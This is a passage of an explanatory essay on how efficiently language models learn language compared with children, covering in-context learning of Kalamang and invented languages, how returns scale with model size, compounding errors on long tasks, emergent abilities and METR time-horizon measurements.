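Children also learn better ways to work out what new words mean. A child who knows "cup" and "spoon" can guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the one unfamiliar object on the table. Grammar also helps. In "the dog is *blicking*", the invented word is probably an action. However, Frank cites simulations in which known words made new ones easier to learn, and this changed the timing of vocabulary growth but didn't by itself make it accelerate. Learning better ways to infer meanings might have a larger effect than knowing more words.

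Models can also learn to learn, but only after much more exposure to language. A large model can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. According to earlier work cited by Charpentier and colleagues, the circuits needed for this develop after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than a hundred times what a three-year-old has heard. The BabyLM organisers found that models trained on 100 million words couldn't reliably learn in context.

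Training models on easy sentences first doesn't close the gap. Many BabyLM entrants have tried it with no consistent benefit, and Frank notes that parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level anyway.

No single explanation accounts for a millionfold difference, but several modest advantages could multiply, and models don't need all of their training data to learn the skills that children have. If knowing the concepts in advance reduces the language needed by a factor of 22, and better training reduces it by the factor of ten that researchers have already achieved, the two together would reduce it by a factor of 220, provided that they don't overlap.

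### Learning one more thing

These counts all start from birth for children and from random parameters for models. An educated adult learning Welsh already knows a lot, as does a trained model learning something new. People disagree about whether trained models still learn less efficiently than humans, and the answer matters more for what models can do in practice than the total amount of language they have needed since the start of training.

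Defenders of current models point to in-context learning. A model can often use unfamiliar software immediately after reading its documentation, and may need only one example to learn a new notation. On this view, training a model from scratch takes a lot of data, but the model can then learn each new thing from about as little data as a person would need.

Patel argues that models are still inefficient learners. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. A model may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning, while a student might practise it once or twice.

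Companies may train a model more than it needs. As Patel acknowledges, they can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so it pays to train a model far more thoroughly than anyone would train a person. A thousand attempts at one problem also don't provide a thousand pieces of new information, since the model generates the attempts itself. People rehearse in their heads too, but they have to fit this into the same few waking hours as everything else, and they still learn from far fewer attempts.

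Much of the disagreement is about whether the learning has to last. A model loses what it learned in context when the session ends, unless somebody saves the material and supplies it again. A person who reads a manual remembers some of it next month and can build on it. The defenders are mostly describing learning in context, while Patel is describing changes to the parameters. Models could be about as efficient as people at learning in context but much less efficient at learning through parameter changes.

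In the previous section's Python experiments, which measured lasting changes, the models' marginal efficiency was far better than their total efficiency. But a programmer could learn to write good Python from a long textbook, which is about the length of the example's million characters of Python. From that much Python, a model with 100 million parameters only became somewhat better at predicting it. Current models are thousands of times larger, but they have already been trained on enormous amounts of Python, so repeating the comparison with them would require a language absent from their training data.

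## Do larger models learn an unfamiliar language faster?

Larger models learn unfamiliar languages somewhat faster, but not in proportion to their size. In the most direct comparison so far, a model 4.5 times larger needed about a third less text to reach the same level in languages with invented vocabularies, such as Klingon, an elasticity of about 0.3. Returns look much steeper when the larger model already has some ability in the language, or when the test counts only perfect translations.

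A trained model can learn a language through further training on examples. It can also learn one in context, from a grammar and a word list in its prompt (the text it processes before it answers).

### Reading a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has hardly any written texts, so language models learn almost nothing about it in training, but a linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models material from this grammar, a word list and example sentences, and had them translate short sentences. They scored the results with chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shares with a reference translation. The best model scored 45.8 into Kalamang and 44.7 into English. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0 and 51.6.

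The human score is a rough benchmark. Aycock, Stap and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each translation direction, and that the person could keep learning from the test itself. When Google's Gemini team repeated the comparison in 2024, the human learner also rated the translations, including their own.

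Aycock and colleagues then tested which parts of the book help. They separated the translated example sentences from the grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their scores use chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
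| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations make up four-fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples raised scores in only one translation direction, by 3.6 points. When the researchers laid the examples out more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss, that advantage shrank to 0.7 points. The scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared somewhere in the prompt, so a model mostly needs to find the right words for this task.

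A much smaller model could also do well with the same material. Aycock and colleagues took a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters that already covered about 200 languages and trained it for an hour on the book's examples. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. Experience of translating helped more here than having six times the parameters, since Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, scored 9.7 and 22.1 with the examples in its prompt.

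### Larger grammars and larger models

Newer models can use grammatical rules without examples. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, generated pairs of artificial languages and gave models a complete set of rules for translating between them. Some rules set the word order, and others pair words across the two languages. Since a computer generated every word, these languages could not have appeared in any model's training data.

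The table shows the share of sentences that each model translated perfectly when it had to move the verb to the end of the sentence. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, listed here from most to least capable, in August 2025.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97% | 98% | 5% |
| 837 | 91% | 58% | 1% |
| 4,037 | 75% | 8% | 0% |
| 8,037 | 49% | 1% | 0% |

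GPT-5 had no advantage over GPT-5 mini with the smallest grammar, but got nine times as many sentences right with a grammar of 4,037 rules. Even with the smallest grammar, GPT-5 nano usually found the right words but put them in the wrong order. When both languages had the same word order, GPT-5 nano translated 89% of sentences perfectly with a similarly small grammar.

Much of this apparent steepness comes from the scoring, which counts a whole sentence as wrong if one word is wrong. On chrF++, which gives partial credit, GPT-5 scored 97 and GPT-5 mini scored 65 with 4,037 rules, a ratio of 1.5 instead of nine. The gap also depends on details of the test. In another of the paper's experiments, with 5,000 rules and no verb endings, both models translated 80% of the sentences perfectly. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, so we can't calculate an elasticity for any of these results.

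Petty and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 3 models, whose sizes are public. With the smallest grammar, the models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters produced almost nothing relevant, scoring 11 on chrF++. The model with 12 billion scored 77, though it never got a whole sentence right. Tripling the size from 4 billion to 12 billion therefore multiplied the score by seven, an elasticity of about 1.7. This is the clearest case of steep returns to size in learning from a prompt, but it rests on one increase in size within one family of models, on a test that the two smaller models failed completely.

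Training can get a model past such a step without making it larger. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (June 2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues trained two models, with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters, by rewarding good translations in eleven languages. They then tested the models on five unrelated languages, including Kalamang and Wolof. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and short grammar passages. The larger model's average chrF score on the new languages rose from 18 to 27, and the smaller one's from 14 to 24.

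Ordinary training on the same translations, by contrast, improved scores on the languages in the training set but halved the larger model's score on the new ones, to 9. The model had apparently learned those particular languages but become worse at using its prompt. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the more general skill of working from a dictionary and examples.

The study also confirms that the grammar contributes little. With everything in the prompt, the larger model scored 34.6 when translating into Kalamang. Versions trained and tested without the grammar scored 33.2, without the example sentences 27.3, and without the dictionary 26.3. The grammar passages were short extracts, and a model this small may not be able to apply them. GPT-5's results suggest that stronger models can use rules that are complete and unambiguous, but the rules in grammar books seldom are.

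A model can start to learn a language from plain text in its prompt, without translations. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a model only on artificial sequences with hidden patterns, so it had never processed human language. When the model then received Wikipedia text in six languages, its predictions kept improving throughout a prompt of a million bytes, even though its parameters stayed fixed. A million bytes is roughly 200,000 English words, which a toddler hears in about 11 days. By the end of the prompt, the model's predictions were still worse than those of ordinary language models trained on trillions of tokens. The study shows that a model can acquire the ability to learn languages without already knowing any, but it doesn't show how that ability grows with model size.

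### Training on invented languages

Further training allows a more direct test, because researchers can count the tokens a model needs to learn a language. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects translated sentences in 21 constructed languages, invented for novels, films, international communication or experiments. Some, such as Interlingua, borrow their vocabulary from European languages. Others, such as Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya, have words that resemble nothing in English.

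They first tested 12 models without extra training. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly translated "A woman is reading" into Klingon. The other ten models have public parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. When translating into languages with invented vocabularies, these ten scored on average 1.8 points lower than copying the English sentence would have, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 15.6 points higher. The companies don't disclose these two models' sizes or how much Klingon they were trained on, so the large gap could come from more exposure as easily as from greater size.

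The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on eight of the languages. In Klingon and Quenya, its average score for translating from English rose only from 8 to 10 over the first 16,000 tokens, then climbed to 32 by 131,000 tokens and 62 by a million. Scores in languages with borrowed vocabularies started much higher and rose smoothly. The sudden climb came from more exposure to the language rather than from the model's size, since the smaller models in the study had a similar flat start.

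Jeong and colleagues also published the scores of models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters from the same family at each doubling of the training data. Interpolating between those points gives the number of tokens that each model needed to reach a fixed score when translating from English:

| Language | Target score | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | Elasticity, 2 to 9 billion |
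|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 40 | 990,000 | 850,000 | 700,000 | 0.23 |
| Klingon | 40 | 510,000 | 410,000 | 350,000 | 0.26 |
| Quenya | 50 | 410,000 | 310,000 | 250,000 | 0.33 |
| Ido | 45 | 290,000 | 130,000 | 82,000 | 0.83 |
| Interlingua | 60 | 74,000 | 33,000 | 14,000 | 1.1 |
| Esperanto | 50 | 950,000 | 210,000 | 13,000 | 2.9 |

The returns to size are clearly sublinear for the first three languages, whose words hardly resemble those of any natural language. Translating from Klingon and Quenya into English gives almost the same elasticities, 0.27 and 0.31. Kim and colleagues' experiments with scarce text also implied an elasticity of about 0.3. At that elasticity, a model ten times larger would need half as much text.

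The returns for the last three languages are much steeper because the larger models started closer to the target. Before any extra training, the model with 9 billion parameters scored 49.5 in Esperanto, half a point below the target, while the model with 2 billion scored 41.4. If the target had been 49, the larger model would have needed no new text, and the elasticity would have been infinite.

This helps explain the elasticity of 2.1 that Hernandez and colleagues' formula gave for models trained on English and then on Python. Size helps in these cases mainly because a larger model can apply more of what it has already learned to the new language. When little of that learning applies, as with Klingon vocabulary, size helps much less.

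The comparison covers only a 4.5-fold range of sizes, with one training run for each model and language. All the models used the same training settings, which may suit some sizes better than others. Token counts may also differ slightly between models, since the Klingon collection came to fewer tokens for the smallest one. But the elasticities for the three unfamiliar vocabularies are close together, and random variation between runs would have to be large to bring them up to 1.

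Size matters less when the models come from different families. OLMo 2, an older model with 13 billion parameters, needed about 250,000 tokens to reach a score of 50 translating Quenya into English. The Qwen model with 2 billion parameters needed the same number, though the two models divide text into tokens differently.

### Scrambled English

Another way to create an unfamiliar language is to alter a familiar one. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rearranged about 10 million words of English according to fixed rules. One rule shuffles each sentence in a way that depends only on its length. Another moves a marker for singular or plural four words past its verb. A model that learns the rule can recover the original sentence. For comparison, the researchers also shuffled sentences at random, which leaves no rule to learn.

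They measured perplexity, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. These are the results after training on each version of the text:

| Text | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.24 | 2.71 | 2.47 |
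| Shuffled by a fixed rule | 36.79 | 3.30 | 2.89 |
| Shuffled at random | 42.73 | 3.62 | 3.44 |

Within the Qwen family, a 28-fold increase in size reduced perplexity on unaltered text by only 9%, an elasticity of about 0.03. The reduction is small partly because the models were already good at English, so the extra difficulty of the scrambled text is more informative. With the fixed shuffle, perplexity was 22% higher than on unaltered text for the smallest model and 17% higher for the largest, which means that the increase in loss from shuffling was a fifth smaller. The increase in loss from displaced markers was nearly halved.

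Both are small gains for 28 times the parameters. The penalty for the fixed shuffle didn't shrink between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so all of the improvement came with the final doubling to 14 billion. The penalty for random shuffling grew with model size, as expected, because random shuffling destroys patterns in normal word order that larger models rely on.

Jia and colleagues conclude that scale makes such languages learnable. They base this largely on how much worse GPT-2 did than modern models. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had a perplexity of 4.58 on the unaltered text, about a fifth of GPT-2's, although the Llama model is only eight or nine times larger. If size explained the whole difference, the elasticity would be 0.76, which is 27 times the figure for the Qwen family.

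But the comparison doesn't isolate size. By the paper's estimates, Llama's earlier training used nearly 8,000 times as much compute as GPT-2's, which implies it had processed about 900 times as much text. The test material includes old books, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia, and the newer models may have trained on some of the same passages.

The models also divide text into different tokens, which affects their perplexity. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 100. If the word is a single token, its perplexity is 100. If it is two tokens with a probability of 1 in 10 each, its perplexity is 10, though the model is no better at predicting the word. Since the rules rearrange tokens, GPT-2 and Llama were also learning slightly different scrambled languages. The Qwen models avoid these problems because they come from a single family and had the same amount of earlier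 training.

### Does command of a language grow with size?

If larger models learn languages much better, they should have a much better command of them after the same training. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, tested this on 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They averaged scores on vocabulary, grammar and meaning, using tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They also tested how many facts the models had memorised.

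The fitted lines imply that a model ten times larger would score about 7 percentage points higher on linguistic competence and 14 points higher on factual knowledge. Size explained about half of the variation between models in linguistic competence and 81% in factual knowledge. Model family also made a large difference to language scores. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 67%, while a Gemma model with 9 billion scored 61%.

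Within the Qwen family, linguistic competence scores rose from 62% to 77% as model size increased 66-fold. Guessing would score nearly 50%, so the margin above guessing roughly doubled, an elasticity of about 0.17. This is sublinear, but the tests may be too easy to show how much the largest models have gained.

Model size matters more for some parts of a language than for others. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested models on expressions like "let alone" and "not to mention". Even the smallest models did well on tests of their form, but understanding of their meaning tended to rise with the number of parameters. Still, a few models with only 400 million parameters got more than 90% right on both. *CxMP* (2026) found a similar difference across ten sizes of one model family. The small models did reasonably well at grammar, while understanding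 of most constructions improved with size.

Models may also represent grammatical distinctions that ordinary tests miss. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell correct from incorrect sentences using the internal activations of 25 models. The classifiers worked for 13% of 67 grammatical contrasts in a model with 14 million parameters, and for 94% in one with 14 billion. Size predicted success better than the other factors the study considered. The number of contrasts rose only sevenfold for a thousandfold increase in size, an elasticity of 0.28. The two models also differed in training.

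Training on a language can matter more than model size. *TatBLiMP* (2026) tested knowledge of the grammar of Tatar, a Turkic language. Two models trained on Tatar, with 125 million and 478 million parameters, chose the correct sentence about 97% of the time. Four general models with 31 billion to 120 billion parameters scored between 80% and 92%, and the largest of them did worst. Their size only partly made up for their lack of training on Tatar.

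Nearly all these studies measure how well models do after a given amount of training, so they don't show how much less exposure a larger model would need. ConlangBench's learning curves come closest, but no study has measured the exposure needed to reach a fixed level in an unfamiliar language across a wide range of model sizes, such as 100 million to 100 billion parameters. If the elasticity stayed at 0.3 over that range, the largest model would need an eighth as much text as the smallest. If the returns levelled off early, it might need half as much. These two possibilities look almost the same over a 4.5-fold range of model sizes.

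## How can small improvements produce steep rises in capability?

A model that gets slightly better at each word or step can get much better at whole tasks, because one mistake can spoil a long task. Some skills also appear suddenly, when a model learns a new rule. But compounding errors alone don't make the returns to model size steep. The length of task a model can complete grows only as fast as its error rate falls, and in the best measurements so far, the error rate falls more slowly than size grows.

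### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give credit only when every part of an answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets each part right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If accuracy on each part rises to 95%, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. Its score rises more than fivefold, while a score that gave partial credit would rise by about a fifth. Much of GPT-5's ninefold lead over GPT-5 mini on artificial languages came from this kind of scoring.

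Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extend this argument to scaling laws. If L is the removable loss per token and an answer has T tokens, the chance of getting the whole answer right is about

e^(−L × T).

With the Chinchilla exponents, halving the removable loss L takes about 90 times the training compute. Suppose a model has a removable loss of 0.1 per token on answers of 50 tokens. It gets 0.7% of them right, and successive 90-fold increases in compute raise this to 8%, 29% and 54%. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the score stays near zero and then rises steeply, although the loss halves at each step.

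The rise looks sudden only because of the axis, since those three increases multiply compute by 729,000. The same formula limits how steeply the score can rise with size. If L falls as the 0.34 power of size, as in Hoffmann's law with plenty of text, the elasticity of the score is 0.34 times the negative natural logarithm of the score. The score then grows by a larger percentage than size does only while the model gets fewer than about 5% of answers right. Going from 10% to 90% takes almost 9,000 times the parameters. All-or-nothing scoring can hide early progress, but it can't make such slow improvement look like a jump over a small range of sizes.

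### Long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing H steps is p^H. To find the number of steps it can complete with chance s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Steps at a 50% chance | Steps at an 80% chance |
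|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the number of steps that gives a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that number about ten times larger, even when accuracy rises by less than one percentage point.

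*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make AI progress look slower than it is. To measure performance on long tasks directly, the researchers gave models a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge and no plan of their own.

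Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 27 billion, without letting the models write out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, so its average accuracy per turn must have been about 95.5% or lower. At a constant 99% accuracy, its chance wouldn't have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains didn't appear to diminish. However, Sinha and colleagues tested no more than four sizes in either family and didn't fit a scaling law.

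Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, though this decline nearly vanished in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Models made more errors when the history contained more, and greater size didn't prevent this. One likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the same pattern, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer weren't affected by errors in the history.

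This finding has a limited effect on the formula, because if a task fails at the first mistake, later mistakes can't lower the score. The failures within 15 turns must therefore have begun when the record contained no earlier mistakes. Errors that lead to more errors matter most in work where a model could otherwise recover from a mistake.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3, which has about 670 billion parameters, couldn't do even four. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size built on V3, did more than 100. Among the leading models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432, and GPT-5 could do 2,176. If their errors were independent, Gemini made one mistake in about 540 steps and GPT-5 made one in about 9,800. GPT-5 was therefore less than 0.2 percentage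 points more accurate at each step, but could complete a task 18 times as long. The companies don't publish these models' sizes, so we can't calculate an elasticity from these results.

### When mistakes aren't independent

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task, in 10,664 runs. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell with task length roughly as p^H predicts. In the other eight, models succeeded almost every time up to some length and then failed abruptly.

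In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters always succeeded with four links and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. At a constant error rate, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 links (0.87 squared), but its actual success rate was 13%. The scores are imprecise because they look like fractions of 15 trials, but the shortfall is too large to be chance. In the longer runs across all tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

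Other work has found similar departures from the formula. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks, earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, and accuracy can fall sharply. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful null model rather than an established law. It concludes that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

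If accuracy declines during a task, improvements at each step do less to increase the length of task that can be completed. Suppose the chance of a mistake rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken. The accumulated risk then grows as the square of the task's length, so cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the achievable length by only 3.2.

A model that corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes can complete tasks about ten times longer than one that corrects none. If larger models make fewer mistakes and also miss a smaller share of them, the two gains multiply and could make the returns steep. So far, there is little evidence that this happens reliably. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their running total at every turn, Gemma models did better at first but ran out of room in their prompts sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved.

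### Skills that arrive all at once

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a typical chart, scores stay at the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, then climb.

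A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that all-or-nothing scores produce apparent jumps, while continuous scores improve smoothly and predictably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also contrasts sharp jumps in exact-match scores with smooth changes in the probabilities that models assign to individual tokens.

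That explains many jumps but not all of them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that about 8% of the most jump-like tests in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, still showed jumps in Schaeffer's own analysis. They looked for the cause by training many models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data.

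Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models at each size to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one that moves the first auxiliary verb. The test used sentences on which the rules disagree, such as "The boy who is crying is hungry", so a model scored 100% if it had learned the correct rule and 0% if it had learned the simpler one. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The models also split into separate groups when the researchers measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split.

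In another experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. None of the smallest models could do it. Among models with at least three layers, some training runs succeeded and others failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. But a company usually trains only one model of each size. If the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 80% between two sizes, the company may find that its smaller model can't do the task and its larger one can.

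On this evidence, each side was partly right. A model can learn a rule as a whole, and may need to be some minimum size to do so. But the smallest published model that has learned the rule can be much larger than that minimum, and its size depends partly on luck.

In the steepest result from the previous section, Gemma 3's score on an artificial language rose sevenfold between 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. That score gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise. The larger model may have acquired something the smaller one lacked, but with only one model of each size, we can't tell whether another 4-billion-parameter model would have acquired it too.

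Training on more text can also produce a sudden rise in capability. The circuits for in-context learning include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer formed these circuits abruptly during training. Before that, in-context learning lowered their loss by less than 0.15. The review also describes research suggesting that difficult abilities appear once a model's overall loss falls below a critical level. If so, a small model trained on more text could gain the same ability as a larger one trained on less.

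### How loss can stay smooth when skills don't

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn many separate skills, roughly in order of how much each one lowers the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the loss is the sum of the frequencies of the skills a model hasn't yet learned. The model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that the loss falls smoothly.

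Suppose that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34, and that the number of skills a model learns is proportional to its size. The loss from missing skills is then proportional to 1/size^0.34, like the size term in Hoffmann's law. If one model has learned the 100 most common skills, a model ten times larger has learned the first 1,000. The measured return to this increase in size depends on the measure used. The number of skills rises tenfold, an elasticity of 1, while the loss from missing skills falls by 54%. On a test of the 500th most common skill, the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds.

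This is a possible mechanism for the guess in *Scaling laws vs individual differences* that the number of solvable tasks could grow in proportion to size. But each new skill is less useful than the last on ordinary text, where the thousandth comes up 22 times less often than the hundredth. The mechanism also assumes that the number of skills grows in proportion to size, which needs its own evidence and can't be true of vocabulary without more exposure.

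Another weakness of the theory is that it usually treats skills as independent, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model that lacks only one component of several abilities could therefore gain them all at once by learning that component. Such dependence would make some jumps larger than the simple theory predicts, but would also delay abilities that need many components.

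### Does compounding make the returns to size steep?

If a model's mistakes are independent, the length of task it can complete is proportional to one divided by its error rate. Because mistakes compound over a task, a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase that length. But if the error rate is inversely proportional to model size to the power k, task length grows as size to the power k, so the returns to size are still sublinear whenever k is below 1.

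The invented translators in the first section had a k of 1, so a sixteenfold increase in size made their faultless passages sixteen times longer. With a k of 0.34, the same increase would make them only 2.6 times longer. The returns to training compute are even flatter. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that doubling the length takes 90 times the compute, so a tenfold increase would take about 3 million times as much. Actual task lengths have grown much faster over time than this would suggest, but developers have improved their training methods as well as adding compute.

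Compounding also doesn't change how fast a model learns. A model that translates each word with 99% accuracy has an even chance of translating 69 words without an error, whatever its size. If a larger model needs half as much Welsh text to reach 99% accuracy, it also needs half as much to reach 69 words, because both measure the same skill. The length of passage a model can translate can therefore rise steeply with its size even if the elasticity in exposure is 0.3.

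*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured k directly, using models that read problems as images and draw their working one frame at a time. On arithmetic and factual questions, the error rate at each step fell from 17.4% with 7.6 million parameters to 3.7% with 458 million. The fitted k was 0.36, and a curve fitted only to the smaller models predicted the largest one's error rate to within 2%. If mistakes are independent, a model has an even chance of completing about 4 steps without a mistake at the higher error rate and about 18 at the lower one, so 60 times the parameters gives about five times as many steps.

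Their models improved much more steeply on whole word problems. Between 7.6 million and 130 million parameters, the share solved rose from 3.7% to 78.6%, an elasticity of about 1.1. If errors had fallen as slowly as on the other tasks, compounding would have raised the score to only about 30%. Errors on word problems may have fallen faster, or the larger models may have acquired skills that the smallest one lacked. Reinforcement learning also produced a large rise without any increase in size, taking a 130-million-parameter model from 24% to 85% on the same kind of problem.

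The addition experiment by Laber and colleagues is a more direct test of how task length grows with size. The table gives the length scale for all five models, over which the chance of a right answer falls to about 37% of its starting value:

| Parameters | Length scale | Elasticity from previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26 numbers | – |
| 7 billion | 67 numbers | 0.6 |
| 14 billion | 131 numbers | 1.0 |
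| 32 billion | 212 numbers | 0.6 |
| 70 billion | 364 numbers | 0.7 |

The lengths at which success halves are about 30% shorter, but they grow at the same rate, with no sign of levelling off. The overall exponent is 0.69, which is twice the size exponent in Hoffmann's law but still clearly below 1. The largest model has a different base, but this seems to matter little, because the elasticity between the smallest and largest of the other four models is 0.68.

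The exponents for the other three tasks were lower and less certain. For finding the number at a given position in a list, the exponent was 0.52, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.86. It was 0.25 for deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, and 0.07 for checking whether brackets match, and the intervals for these two tasks include zero. Both estimates depend heavily on how the researchers treated guessing, because a model that always answers can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, while the smaller models often gave no answer. An analysis that ignored this difference gave 0.69 for both tasks but fitted the data much less well.

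Larger models also didn't consistently use fewer tokens to reach an answer. On addition problems of a typical length, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote about 3,300 tokens per correct answer, and the 70-billion-parameter model wrote about 9,000. Each token also takes more compute in a larger model, so the larger model, which could add longer lists, used considerably more compute per answer.

All five models were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Learning from the same model may have narrowed the gap between the small models and the large ones, so models trained independently could have a higher exponent. The five models also come from a single family that is well behind the leading models of late 2026, and nobody has published the same measurement for a family of leading models with known sizes.

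## How much of the rapid rise in capability comes from growing inputs?

The length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete is growing about tenfold a year. Effective compute, which combines training compute with gains from better algorithms and data, has been growing at roughly the same rate or faster. Growing inputs could therefore explain the whole rise without steep returns. Dividing the growth rate of task length by that of effective compute gives an elasticity between about 0.5 and 1.3 on current figures, and most of the uncertainty is about how fast effective compute is growing.

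### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. A model attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against task length, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

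A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time across such tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

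The growth rate depends on the starting date. Using 228 tasks, METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older doubling time of seven months.

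### How reliable are long horizons?

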